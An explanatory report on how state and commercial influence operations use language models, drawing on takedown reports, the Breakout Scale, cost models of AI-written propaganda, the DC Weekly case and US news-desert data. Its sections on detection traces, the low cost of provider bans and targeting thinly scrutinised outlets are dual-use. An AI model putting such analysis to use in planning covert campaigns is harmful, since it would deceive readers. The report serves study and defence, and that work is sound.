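# Why AI-enabled influence operations seek out low-scrutiny information environments

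## Influence operations, takedown reports and what scrutiny means

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. One such operation placed articles on real African news websites under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", an invented commentator on African affairs with a claimed doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway. The articles typically praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI traced articles under his name to a ChatGPT account that probably originated in Russia, part of an operation it called "No Bell". It found 53 articles with his byline and matched the face in his author photograph to an old profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

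Code for Africa, a data-journalism non-profit, then found that 42 articles had been published 77 times on at least 27 websites in eight countries, according to Vanguard's *AI ‘expert’ exposed* (2026). Of those 77 publications, 45 were on platforms associated with Independent Media, one of South Africa's largest media groups. ADF Magazine, drawing on the same investigation, reports 38 articles and 73 publications. Vanguard, a Nigerian outlet, had also published Godsin's work and removed it after Code for Africa got in touch.

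These were planted articles, meaning articles from an influence operation that a real news outlet publishes without disclosing their origin. It is often unclear whether the editors knew. Thirteen of the 27 websites had already turned up in investigations of foreign manipulation, and the editors of some of those may have known where the articles came from. Other operations also plant articles. An Iranian operation that OpenAI shut down in October 2026 used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

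Operators may choose outlets like these because few people there check the articles. They may also want to reach those particular readers, or to have an article in a real newspaper to show to others. Telling these motives apart is harder than it looks and depends on who the operators are, how outsiders learn about them, and what checking involves.

### Who runs the operations, and what AI does for them

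An influence operation can spread accurate information. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) defines one as an effort to influence public debate or decisions that relies at least partly on covert activity. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, likewise acts against coordination and false identities, regardless of what the accounts post. One Russian network described in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, to American readers.

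Some operators work directly for a state. OpenAI banned an account holder associated with Chinese law enforcement whose status reports pointed to at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Others are companies acting in their own interest. Code for Africa concluded in 2022 that Independent Media had used an invented journalist, "Jamie Roz", to help draw attention away from its parent company's troubles with South African banks. Still others run campaigns for paying clients. Meta removed an Israel-based network of 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts that it believes served several clients at once, with partisan content in Togo and Gabon and anti-immigrant campaigns in France, Britain and Australia. *Influence for Hire in Africa* (Cornelissen, Findlay and Scholtz, 2026) describes a market of paid influencers who take the work out of economic need and are exploited by both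 domestic and foreign interests.

These groups overlap because states hire commercial operators. The operators in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, publishes through a network of fake news websites known as CopyCop (some sources use the two names interchangeably). In *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the research firm Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) report that CopyCop added more than 200 websites in 2025, and they link the network to a Moscow think tank and to Russian military intelligence. Some of its sites pose as local papers in towns that never had them. Such fake local news sites, often called "pink slime", present themselves as a community's own news outlets while hidden political, foreign or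 commercial interests run them.

Meta found generative AI in use in every covert network it described in August 2026. Operators use it to draft articles and batches of comments, to translate, and to make logos and faces. Some also build what Meta calls full-stack synthetic personas, in which the profile photograph, the talking video and the biography are all artificial. Operators of a campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, used ChatGPT to translate Russian articles into Argentinian Spanish.

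Influence operations use AI for a surprising amount of clerical work. The Russians behind "Dark Clark", an operation in Latin America, used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also ran a fake research centre. Much of what it published appears to have been original work by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

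AI does not usually bring influence operations more readers. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told KQED in 2024 that it helps operators with volume and translation but does not solve their main problem, distribution. OpenAI's later cases support this. Posts from a single AI-generated batch drew either tens of thousands of views or almost none, most likely depending on how popular the posting account was. One Facebook page in the Godsin operation had about 3,000 followers, and three newer ones had almost none. An operator who can generate unlimited text but has no following has an obvious reason to seek publication in a newspaper that already has readers.

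### Takedown reports

Much of the public evidence comes from takedown reports, in which social platforms and AI developers describe operations whose accounts or pages they have removed. Meta has published them since 2017 and now does so twice a year. OpenAI's first on covert influence was *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also published cases.

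A typical entry from Meta covers an Iranian network aimed mainly at Nigeria and South Africa. It lists 23 Facebook accounts, 13 pages, one group and 11 Instagram accounts, gives the number of followers (about 12,800 for the pages), and describes the messages the network spread and its false identities, which included nurses and women's rights advocates. When operators bought advertising, Meta also reports how much they spent. OpenAI sees different evidence because it can read the instructions that operators type, which is how it knows that Godsin's ghostwriter had a manager who sent edits in Russian.

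Each company sees mainly its own service, so the reports are a skewed sample of influence operations. Operators can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run out of the developer's sight. OpenAI found signs that the Chinese police operation relied on such models. Companies fill some of the gaps by sharing leads. A tip from Meta started the Godsin investigation, and information from OpenAI led Meta to another Russian network.

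Government agencies and research firms also publish investigations that cover many of the same topics as platforms' takedown reports, though they can't close accounts themselves. VIGINUM, the French agency that watches for foreign digital interference, has written a technical report on Storm-1516. The US Justice Department released an affidavit in 2024 on Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitates the websites of real newspapers. Graphika and Recorded Future do similar work commercially.

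Many of these investigators use the actor-behaviour-content framework, which separates who runs an operation, how they deceive people, and what they publish. This helps because investigators can often establish deceptive behaviour, such as running a "Kenya Watchtower" page that was originally called "Farmtown5", more easily than they can identify who paid for the operation or show that an opinion is false.

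### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo devised the six-category Breakout Scale because outsiders can rarely observe whether an operation changed anyone's mind, but they can observe where its material first appeared and whether people outside that community picked it up.

1. The material stays in one community on one platform. OpenAI put here the Chinese accounts that blamed AI data centres for Americans' electricity bills, in posts on X that hardly anyone answered.
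2. The material either spreads between communities on one platform or sits on several platforms without spreading on any. In 2020 Nimmo's example was Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese spam network on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter whose only reactions came from its own accounts.
3. The material spreads on several platforms but does not reach mainstream media. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) places the "International Burke Institute" at the lower end of this category. The institute was a self-described expert community with a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia.
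4. Mainstream media carry the material. OpenAI rated the Godsin operation here, again at the low end.
5. A celebrity or politician repeats it. In September 2016 Donald Trump accused Google of suppressing bad news about Hillary Clinton, a claim that the Russian state outlet Sputnik had helped to circulate. "Dark Clark" is the first operation at this level that OpenAI has disrupted.
6. The operation brings about a policy response or some other concrete action, or it calls for violence. Russian military intelligence hacked the Democratic National Committee in 2016, and the leaked emails led its chairwoman to resign.

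An operation can move up the scale and fall back down it. A high category shows that material spread, but it is weak evidence that readers believed it. Nimmo illustrates the danger of overestimating an operation's effect with two opposing rallies that Russian operators organised in Houston in 2016. He took them for a success until he considered that fewer than a dozen people had turned up on one side and about 60 on the other.

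The scale is also a poor guide to audience size, though a rather good one to whether an editor let something through. The Burke operators' Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and the operation scored a low 3. The campaign for Rudnev had Facebook pages with a few hundred followers each, but it scored a 4 because some regional news sites in Argentina published its articles. One article on a lightly edited site can thus outrank a sizeable following. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* raises a further problem: some operations work by building relationships inside a community and do not need wide exposure.

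None of OpenAI's first cases, in May 2024, scored above 2, The Record reported at the time. The 4s and the 5 of 2026 are much higher, but they are only a handful of cases, and planted articles account for the 4s.

### Five kinds of scrutiny

Scrutiny is the chance that a reporter, editor, moderator, fact-checker or researcher sees a false item and challenges it. These people do different jobs at different times, and the Godsin articles encountered some of them but not others.

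Reporters on the ground can check whether something happened. For example, a reporter in Orania, an Afrikaner-only town in South Africa's Northern Cape, could have asked people there about a September 2025 Godsin article suggesting that the United States was secretly sending aid to the town.

Editors can be casual about deciding whether to print what they are sent. Al Jazeera's *The ‘ghost reporters’ writing pro-Russian propaganda in West Africa* describes a 2022 message in which a Togolese website editor asked a newspaper in Burkina Faso for its conditions for running an "already edited article". The paper quickly agreed to have a look. Paid content may bypass the newsroom. The South African, for example, carried a Godsin piece as partner content under the name of the site's own campaign manager.

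Meta took down 37 Facebook accounts and 29 pages in the network around Godsin, but it could not remove the articles on the newspapers' own websites.

Fact-checkers test claims that are already circulating. Meta's fact-checking partners rate posts as False, Partly False, Altered or Missing Context. Africa Check covers Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, and Godsin's work appeared in all three. Its checks from 2024 include a bogus government grant and sham cancer cures. A fact-checker has much less to rate in an opinion essay by a professor who does not exist.

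Researchers tend to investigate last but in the most depth. The byline had appeared by September 2024, about seventeen months before OpenAI's report and Code for Africa's count.

South Africa, where most of the articles ran, does have media scrutiny. DFRLab, a research group that tracks disinformation, credits the country's independent media and civil society with working hard against falsehoods in the 2024 elections. Rival journalists had already exposed suspect bylines at Independent Media, and the Press Council had ordered the group to apologise for a column under one of them. The weak point was the editors at one large group, and that was enough for the articles to be published. The Sunday Independent retracted the Orania story after eight days, but the story spread to a YouTube channel with nearly two million subscribers. A rural American county, by contrast, may have no local reporters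 but plenty of English-speaking moderators and national fact-checkers. Calling either place "low-scrutiny" explains very little without saying which kind of scrutiny is missing.

### Audience and venue

The audience is the people an operation wants to influence. The venue is the site, page, outlet or channel where it publishes, which may be far from the audience. One article from the Godsin operation, published in an African venue but intended for an audience in Washington, proposed the president of Angola for the Nobel Peace Prize. The ChatGPT user stated that the purpose was to antagonise Donald Trump's team. In the Dmitriev campaign, operators placed an article on a pay-to-play site called "Wall Street Publication" and then bought advertisements to bring Americans to it. Nimmo distrusts the term "target audience" and prefers "insertion point", because an investigator can see where material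 was placed but can only guess whom it was for.

The idea that operators seek out neglect can therefore mean either that they publish where nobody checks or that they try to persuade people who lack reliable news. Godsin's articles are fair evidence of the first but much weaker evidence of the second, because the same text could have been written for readers in Johannesburg, officials in Washington or a superior in Russia who wanted to see results.

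Four information environments are probably the most exposed. The simplest is the news desert, which Northwestern University's Medill journalism school defines in its studies as a US county with no locally based source of news. Another is the little-covered foreign dispute, where an editor far from the fighting has few independent reports against which to check a confident commentator. A third is the low-resource language, one with little digital text, whose speakers have weaker AI tools, moderation and fact-checking to protect them. The fourth is the data void, a search term or question with so little reliable material that whoever publishes on it dominates the results from search engines and chatbots.

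## How cheap AI text makes small audiences worth targeting

Until recently, influence operations had little financial reason to enter any of these four environments. A campaign in a new country or language needed staff who could write the language, follow the politics and run fake personas. This fixed cost was about the same for a country of 200 million people as for one of two million, so only a large audience justified it. The Russian operation around the 2016 US election had a team of 400 at the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. At its height the team published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, and it reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, an audience large enough to justify the payroll.

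Language models cut the cost of staffing an influence operation. If one person with a chatbot can do the work of a dozen writers, an audience too small to justify a dozen salaries may justify one. Small audiences also tend to have fewer reporters, moderators and fact-checkers, so false items stay up longer. A blog hosted by the University at Buffalo predicts influence operations in smaller communities, organised around particular causes or local elections.

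### The argument as an inequality

An audience of N people is worth entering when

N × r × v × s > C

The smallest audience worth targeting is C ÷ (r × v × s), where C is the cost of the desk, r is the share of the audience the operation reaches, v is the value to the sponsor of each person reached, and s is the chance that the material survives undetected. The formula simplifies a good deal. For example, it treats survival as all or nothing, but most exposed operations get some use out of their material before they lose it.

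The figures below are invented for illustration. In every row, reaching one person is worth $1 to the sponsor.

| Desk | Cost (C) | Share reached (r) | Survival (s) | Smallest audience worth entering | People it must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | $200,000 | 2% | 0.5 | 20 million | 400,000 |
| AI | $10,000 | 2% | 0.5 | 1 million | 20,000 |
| AI, thin scrutiny | $10,000 | 2% | 0.8 | 625,000 | 12,500 |
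| AI, thin scrutiny, poor distribution | $10,000 | 0.2% | 0.8 | 6.25 million | 12,500 |

Replacing the human desk with a cheaper AI one cuts the smallest audience worth targeting twentyfold, from a country the size of Romania to a large city. Thin scrutiny lowers it further, but by much less. Poor distribution raises it tenfold, which more than cancels the gain from thin scrutiny and undoes half the gain from AI. If the share of the audience reached fell below about 0.06%, the AI desk would need a larger audience than the human desk did, even with thin scrutiny.

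An operator won't necessarily choose an audience that passes this test. Cheap text makes large audiences more profitable too, and a sponsor who can staff only one desk will still prefer the larger audience unless the smaller one is easier to reach, safer or worth more per head. A few thousand voters in a close local election might be worth much more than $1 each. So the inequality is a reason to expect operators to add small audiences to their lists, but a much weaker reason to expect them to abandon large ones.

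### What AI saves

The formal argument goes back to Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), written at Georgetown University. Musser asked when a language model produces social media posts more cheaply than a person, a narrower question than which audiences are worth targeting. Most of his model covers only C, the cost term in the inequality, and leaves out reach, value and survival.

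Musser took wages and workloads from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations. One of these, Cyber Front Z, expected employees to write 200 comments a shift. Across his sources, pay ran from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output from five to 25 posts an hour, which gives an average cost of 44 cents a post. A commercial model in 2023 could write a post for $0.0006 to $0.0024, and Musser allowed up to ten times the higher figure for operators who ran a model on their own machines. On price alone, full automation is far better than paying people to write posts.

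Musser thought that most operators would keep a person to check the output, however, so he compared a writer working alone with a reviewer working through AI drafts. The reviewer is cheaper when

(w ÷ αL + IC) ÷ p < w ÷ L

where w is the hourly wage, L the number of posts a person can write in an hour, α how many times faster reviewing is than writing, IC the computing cost of one draft, and p the share of drafts that are usable. Computing costs so little that the condition comes down to roughly α > 1/p. A reviewer who works four times as fast as a writer breaks even if one draft in four is good enough.

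Musser drew 10,000 combinations of plausible values and found that, on average, a model starts to save money when 25% of its drafts are usable (95% interval: 12% to 51%). Models had probably passed that point already. In an earlier experiment he cites, 16 of 18 propaganda articles written by GPT-3 kept to the intended thesis. If three drafts in four were usable, an operator would save about two thirds of the cost of writing, or about $3 million over a campaign of 10 million posts. The interval around that sum is wide ($430,000 to $9.4 million), partly because no one had measured how fast propagandists review drafts. Musser took his range for α, from two to ten, from studies of programmers using coding assistants.

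His prices are now badly out of date. In 2023 a million posts from GPT-4 cost about $2,400. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, a million posts would cost a little over $1 after three years. The decline slows to 4.7-fold a year once a level of performance is two years old, but even at that rate for all three years, the posts would cost about $23. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for real costs, and theirs cover mathematics, science and games. Other estimates, collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025), range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

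Musser's result hardly depends on which estimate is right. At the midpoints of his ranges, with three in four AI drafts usable, a handwritten post costs 36 cents and a reviewed AI post costs 9.4 cents. (The 44-cent average is higher because the slowest writers pull it up.) If computing were free, the reviewed post would still cost 8.1 cents, because most of the money goes to the person reading the drafts. Further falls in the price of AI would therefore save an operator at most 1.3 cents per post. Better models do save money, since reviewers throw away fewer drafts and may eventually stop reading them.

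This makes the drop from $200,000 to $10,000 in the worked example look optimistic. Musser's largest saving, about 70%, would cut the cost of the desk to $60,000, which needs an audience of 6 million at the same reach and survival. To get down to $10,000, a reviewer would have to approve every draft and work 20 times as fast as a writer, twice the top of Musser's range. In practice, operators would have to do without the reviewer to reach $10,000, and Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, presents evidence that they could. He had four small models, on ordinary consumer hardware, reply to 180 Reddit debates in the voices of eight invented political characters. One of the four then marked all 11,520 replies, with no human involved. He concluded that fully automated production is within reach of small actors. He measured whether the replies stayed in character, but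 did not test whether they persuaded anyone.

Musser's model also leaves out the cost that matters most for small audiences, which is the cost of getting started in an unfamiliar place. He assumed a propaganda outlet that had already paid for its staff and accounts. The best evidence on starting costs comes from *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India. One of them, Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant from northern India, said his local staff used ChatGPT on their phones to translate the local language into English for him. The English was broken but legible, and he felt able to work in any part of the country. His is a legal business with local employees, so the example shows that AI removes the language barrier for a manager, but it doesn't show whether AI can replace people who know the place. *Generative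 Propaganda* also reports that AI is still weaker in many of India's smaller languages.

Covert operations have also spread across languages. A network that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy call "Falsos Amigos", very likely based in China, almost certainly used AI to republish articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN on 11 websites and 16 social media accounts, in languages including English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. The quality was poor, and some pictures still had the CGTN logo. CopyCop has published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili under the names of fictional fact-checking organisations.

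The effect may be smaller than the arithmetic gives for two further reasons. First, text may be a minor part of the budget. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing for them, and AI text does little to reduce that expense. Second, operators may not be trying to minimise costs. Musser points out that a bureaucracy that rewards departments for headcount has no reason to replace staff with software. The Chinese police operation described earlier, with its hundreds of staff and thousands of accounts, looks more like that kind of organisation than like a firm looking for its next market. Companies that run influence operations for paying clients have much stronger reasons to economise.

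### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

If the cost argument is right, an operation that adopts AI should publish more, on a wider range of subjects, without becoming less convincing. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) tested this on DC Weekly in *Generative propaganda*, which has the same title as the interview study in Taiwan and India. The site posed as an American news outlet with fictional journalists, and belonged to the Russian campaign now associated with Storm-1516 and CopyCop. The researchers had identified it before its exposure in December 2023 and had collected a nearly complete archive. They analysed the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023.

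Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word from a few other sites, mostly the far-right American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. From then on, the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched a story published elsewhere on the same day. One article on the first day included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it. The study compares the periods before and after the switch but has no comparison site that did not adopt AI. The researchers acknowledge that something else inside the operation may have changed at the same time.

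Daily output rose 2.4-fold. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so the researchers compared against the busier months before that to avoid overstating the AI's effect. The range of subjects also grew. The site now drew mainly on Fox News and Russian state media, and the model could translate a Russian article or add a cynical tone to a neutral American one. A measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, though it averages how many topics each article mixes and is only an indirect guide to the range of the whole site. On a separate classifier's scale of 0 to 1, coverage of guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and coverage of crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Hamas attacked Israel in October, but the increase remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. They could not tell whether the operators intended the new mix of topics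 or whether it was a by-product of the software.

To compare persuasiveness, the team picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods raised agreement with their main claim well above the level among people who had not read them. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website equally credible in both periods. This is fair evidence that AI did not greatly reduce the articles' persuasiveness, though a test of only 20 articles on one subject could have missed a modest loss.

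The study supports the whole argument less than it first appears to. DC Weekly was already copying its articles, so AI cannot have saved it much writing. AI gave it original wording with the slant the operators wanted, and a steady supply of ordinary news that made the site look like a real outlet. The site was also aimed at readers in the United States, a heavily contested audience. Its operators used cheaper text to expand what they were already doing, so the case is not evidence that cheaper text makes small audiences worth targeting.

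AI can make influence operations both harder and easier to detect. Duplicate text and clumsy translations have long helped investigators recognise them. In Taiwan, Daepp and colleagues report, a common giveaway was a mistake in converting the simplified characters used in mainland China into the traditional ones used in Taiwan, and AI helps operators avoid it. But AI also leaves new traces. DC Weekly published notes in which the model described its instructions, such as to favour Republicans and Trump. OpenAI found in 2024 that other operators had posted a model's refusal to answer on their own websites. It also said that its AI tools had shortened investigations from weeks or months to days.

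Being caught matters less when starting again is cheap. After DC Weekly's exposure, the operators quickly built several similar sites. Musser estimated that a ban from an AI service costs an operator between half an hour and two hours of an employee's time, or about $7. He calculated that a service would have to catch about 4% of all outputs to drive an operator back to human writers. If a slightly worse open-weight model is available, monitoring can add at most about $740,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts, or seven cents a post. Even a poor replacement site is worth building if it brings in more than it costs, and how much it brings in depends on whether anyone reads it.

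### The distribution objection

The main objection, which Ben Nimmo raised in 2024, is that AI does not solve the problem of distribution. He still held this view in a later interview with EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project on Russian disinformation, where he called AI's effect "evolution rather than revolution" and said that a convincing article reaches no one without a distribution network.

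The history of DC Weekly supports his view. Its best-known success was a false story that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media accounts repeated the story, including those of members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted. The site's thousands of AI-written articles served mainly as a backdrop to them.

Nimmo's objection is about r, the share of people reached. AI lowers C and may raise s, but it leaves r roughly unchanged, and when r is close to zero, no saving on writers makes the left-hand side of the inequality large. The argument still partly holds, because a cheaper desk needs fewer readers to cover its costs. The human desk in the table has to reach 400,000 people, and the AI desk 12,500 or 20,000. But the results in most of the table depend heavily on setting r at 2%.

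Real operations seem to reach far less than 2%. The Iranian network that Meta removed in 2026 targeted Nigeria and South Africa, and its Facebook pages had about 12,800 followers, or about 0.004% of the two countries' roughly 300 million people. At the same rate, it would have two followers in a town of 50,000. Follower counts only roughly measure reach, since some followers may be fake and posts can reach people who don't follow the pages. Still, a small audience is worth targeting only if an operation reaches a far larger share of it than operations usually reach in a big country.

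Operators can pay to reach an audience. Daepp and colleagues found what they call an extensive grey market, in which campaigns hire influencers, pay for posts on pages with an established following, or send messages directly to people's phones. The quality varies. One of their interviewees hired an operation to post comments for her, then discovered that the same accounts had been supporting the rival party. Volunteers cost even less. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which a central hub uses AI to write thousands of different messages and real people deliver them. It concludes that interference no longer requires large amounts of capital, so lobbyists, domestic groups and smaller states can now take part.

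Paid reach changes the sums, however. If distribution costs d for each person reached, whether or not the material survives, the condition becomes

N × r × (v × s − d) > C

When scrutiny is thin, a desk costs $10,000 and an operation reaches 2% of an audience, paying 50 cents for each reader raises the smallest audience worth targeting from 625,000 to about 1.7 million. At 80 cents, no audience is worth targeting, because each reader costs as much as they are worth to the operation. The original argument was that small audiences could not repay a fixed cost. The cost of buying a reader is the same in large and small audiences, so the more an operation spends on buying readers, the less AI has changed its choice between them.

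The other way to raise r is to publish where the readers already are. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared the Russian and Iranian campaigns it exposed in October 2026 and found that false stories placed in established media outlets appeared to have reached more people than networks of fake accounts. Thin scrutiny helps an operator more here than the inequality implies. A missing fact-checker or moderator affects only s, the time a false item survives, but an editor who doesn't check submissions also affects r, because a single acceptance delivers the outlet's whole readership at little or no cost. The size of an audience should therefore matter much less to an operator than whether it has a trusted outlet with a careless editor.

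## The case that places without local news are most exposed

An operator can invent a newspaper to fill the gap in a news desert, even though there is no careless editor there to exploit. People who consider news deserts the most exposed argue that readers value local news, that local outlets are closing, and that impostors can take over their names and readers. Researchers at Medill have measured the closures. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, has counted the impostors, and the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, has helped expose Russian ones.

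In a January 2024 survey of about 5,000 US adults, Pew Research Center (2024) found that 85% considered local news outlets at least somewhat important to their community's well-being. Russian operators tried to exploit this goodwill years before ChatGPT. NPR reported in 2018 that the Internet Research Agency had run 48 Twitter accounts with names such as @ElPasoTopNews and @MilwaukeeVoice, which mostly posted real local headlines. Bret Schafer, an analyst at the German Marshall Fund's Alliance for Securing Democracy, thought the agency was building a following that it could later use to shape a breaking story.

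An impostor can also take the name of a defunct newspaper. The Ashland Daily Tidings in Oregon closed in 2023. Oregon Public Broadcasting reported the next year that someone had revived its website with articles that appeared to be AI-generated, under the bylines of real journalists who had never worked there.

### How Medill counts a news desert

Medill's Local News Initiative counted 238 news deserts in October 2026. That was 26 more than a year before, the largest annual rise in at least five years, according to its report *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). Most of the new deserts are in the Midwest. Nearly three newspapers closed each week.

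A county joins the list when the researchers find no professional outlet based there. Their database covers newspapers, digital-only sites, ethnic media, public broadcasters and, since 2026, commercial television, as Zach Metzger, the project's director, explains in the Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). The initiative's *Methodology*, written for the 2025 count, gives the criteria for inclusion. Where possible, researchers read several editions of a newspaper to see whether it covers things like school board meetings. They leave out advertising sheets, monthly publications and AI-generated content farms, and they treat a digital site as closed after six months without new material. For Patch, a chain with 11,000 local domains, a program collects the ten latest stories from each site, and the site counts as active if at least two are original reports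 from the past month.

A county therefore stays on the list if its only local news site is one the researchers recognise as fake, but it can come off if it has a real site that publishes only a couple of original stories a month.

| Medill report | Counties with no local source | Newspaper closures |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 204 | not given here |
| 2024 | 208 | 130 |
| 2025 | 213 | 136 |
| 2026 | 238 | 170, over 14 months |

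The yearly figures do not add up exactly. The Courier-Herald, a newspaper in Washington state, and other outlets reported 213 desert counties in 2025, and 213 plus 26 is 239. Medill probably revised the 2025 figure to 212. Adding television could explain the revision by itself, because counting a new kind of outlet can only take counties off the list. Finding a newspaper the researchers had missed could also explain it. The total number of newspapers hardly changed despite all the closures, from 5,419 in September 2025 to around 5,400 a year later, so new or newly found papers must have offset much of the loss.

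The closure figures need similar care. Poynter (2025) reported 136 closures in the 2025 study, while Fischer (2026), in *Local TV's chokehold makes newspapers look competitive*, gives 148 for the same study, possibly because her total includes mergers. She describes the latest 170 closures as a 15% increase in pace, but they took place over the fourteen months from July 2025 to August 2026, or about 146 a year. If the earlier 148 covered only twelve months, newspapers closed no faster than before.

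The surge in news deserts could still be real, because a closure creates a desert only when it removes a county's last outlet. In 2025, 1,524 counties had only one outlet, usually a weekly paper. Closures are now concentrated among the owners likely to run such papers. Fischer reports that the ten largest newspaper companies accounted for less than 10% of the past year's closures, midsize private chains for more than 40%, and smaller independent owners for about a third. Falling revenue and an 18% rise in the price of newsprint have hurt these midsize and smaller owners.

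After Paddock Publications closed more than a dozen papers in June 2026, a 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois across five counties has essentially no local journalism to provide scrutiny. The nearest regional paper, the Southern Illinoisan, has three news reporters and two sports reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Illinois lost 30 newspapers in fourteen months, more than any other state, even though the state subsidises local news through tax credits.

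Counting by county also hides gaps. What Works' *Digital startups are a bright spot* (2025) notes that Massachusetts has no news-desert counties, yet its 351 cities and towns each have their own council or select board and school committee, and a town with a strong paper may border one with no local news. Other reports overcount by calling every county with one outlet or none a news desert, a definition that covers more than half the country.

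### Counting reporters

A count of outlets is a poor measure of how many people are available to check a story. For the Local Journalist Index, Muck Rack, a public relations software company, and Rebuild Local News, a coalition that campaigns for public support for local journalism, estimate the number of full-time journalists from how often people publish and where. Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026) reports 7.8 journalists per 100,000 residents, compared with about 40 in 2002. About 70% of counties, with 209 million people, fall below the 2026 average. The 2025 figure was 8.2, but the two organisations changed their method in 2026 and warn against close comparison.

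On this measure, thin scrutiny is normal in American counties, and the 238 news deserts are only the extreme cases. That strengthens the argument, because impostors have more room, but it weakens the claim that news deserts are especially exposed. A fake newspaper may be no easier to spot in a county with a single part-time reporter than in a county with none.

The index also covers what local journalists write about. In 77% of counties, the analysts found no education article from the first three months of 2026 that named a local community. This figure probably overstates the lack of coverage, because they could confirm a local connection for only 181,949 of the 4.2 million articles they started with, and a small weekly that puts little of its work online would barely appear in the data. Still, in many places there would be little genuine coverage to contradict a false story about a school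 board.

### What people in news deserts read instead

Medill and the polling firm Qualtrics surveyed 500 residents of news deserts and 500 residents of counties with plenty of local news, according to Briefly's *Many people who live in "local news deserts" don't feel deprived*. The two groups consumed news at nearly the same rate, and many people in news deserts did not feel deprived.

Among daily news consumers in news deserts, 51% said they got local news from non-journalistic sources such as social media groups, influencers, friends and family. beSpacific's *With no local news, those in news deserts turn to social media* quotes Medill's breakdown of what people used every day:

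- social media news groups, such as those on Facebook and Nextdoor: 42%
- local television: 41%
- search engines: 35%
- friends and family: 33%
- social media influencers: 30%

Medill's sample is too small to support its conclusion that slightly more people relied on non-journalistic sources than on news organisations. With 500 respondents, the margin of error is more than four percentage points either way, and it is larger among the daily news consumers alone.

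Two in five people look at local social media groups every day. Someone can post a fake newspaper's articles in these groups, where neighbours already discuss roads and schools, so the newspaper doesn't need subscribers or a delivery route. The job of checking those articles falls to whoever runs the group, who may be a volunteer, and to the platform's moderators.

The word "desert" tends to obscure the check that local television provides. Television newsrooms are usually in a city outside the county, so they don't count as locally based, but they may cover a big story there. This check is weakening too. Medill found 678 distinct television newsrooms in the country, with ten owners holding 75% of the commercial ones, and at least ten newsrooms disappeared through mergers in 2026.

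None of this shows that residents read sites posing as local news outlets. *An evaluation of online information acquisition in US news deserts* (Greene, Pisharody and Shapiro) compared the browsing of millions of people and found little evidence that residents of news deserts visit more low-quality sites than people elsewhere.

### Local news loss outside the United States

Researchers in other countries have measured similar losses, though with different definitions. The Local News Research Project at Toronto Metropolitan University has recorded more than 500 closures of local outlets in over 300 Canadian communities since 2008.

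In Brazil, by contrast, the number of municipalities without a local news outlet fell by nearly 9%, from 2,968 in 2022 to 2,712 in 2023, mainly because new online outlets opened, according to Atlas da Notícia, a national census of news outlets. That is still almost half of the country's 5,570 municipalities, compared with about 8% of US counties. The gap partly reflects the unit of measurement, because Brazilian municipalities are mostly much smaller than the areas a US newspaper serves. Massachusetts journalists make the same complaint about measuring by county.

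Brazil's recovery also suggests that the internet can help local news as well as destroy it. Low costs make it easier for both impostors and real journalists to start a newspaper, though real journalists also have to go out and report. In the United States, Medill counted about 300 new outlets over five years, but most are in cities and few are in the rural counties that have lost their papers.

### From automated pages to AI-written sites

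The term "pink slime" predates the current generation of AI. It dates from 2012, when a former worker at Journatic, which supplied American newspapers with cheap local copy, compared its product to the filler in ground beef. Some of Journatic's articles had appeared under invented bylines. Its founder, Brian Timpone, later built his own networks of local news sites, the best known of which is Metric Media.

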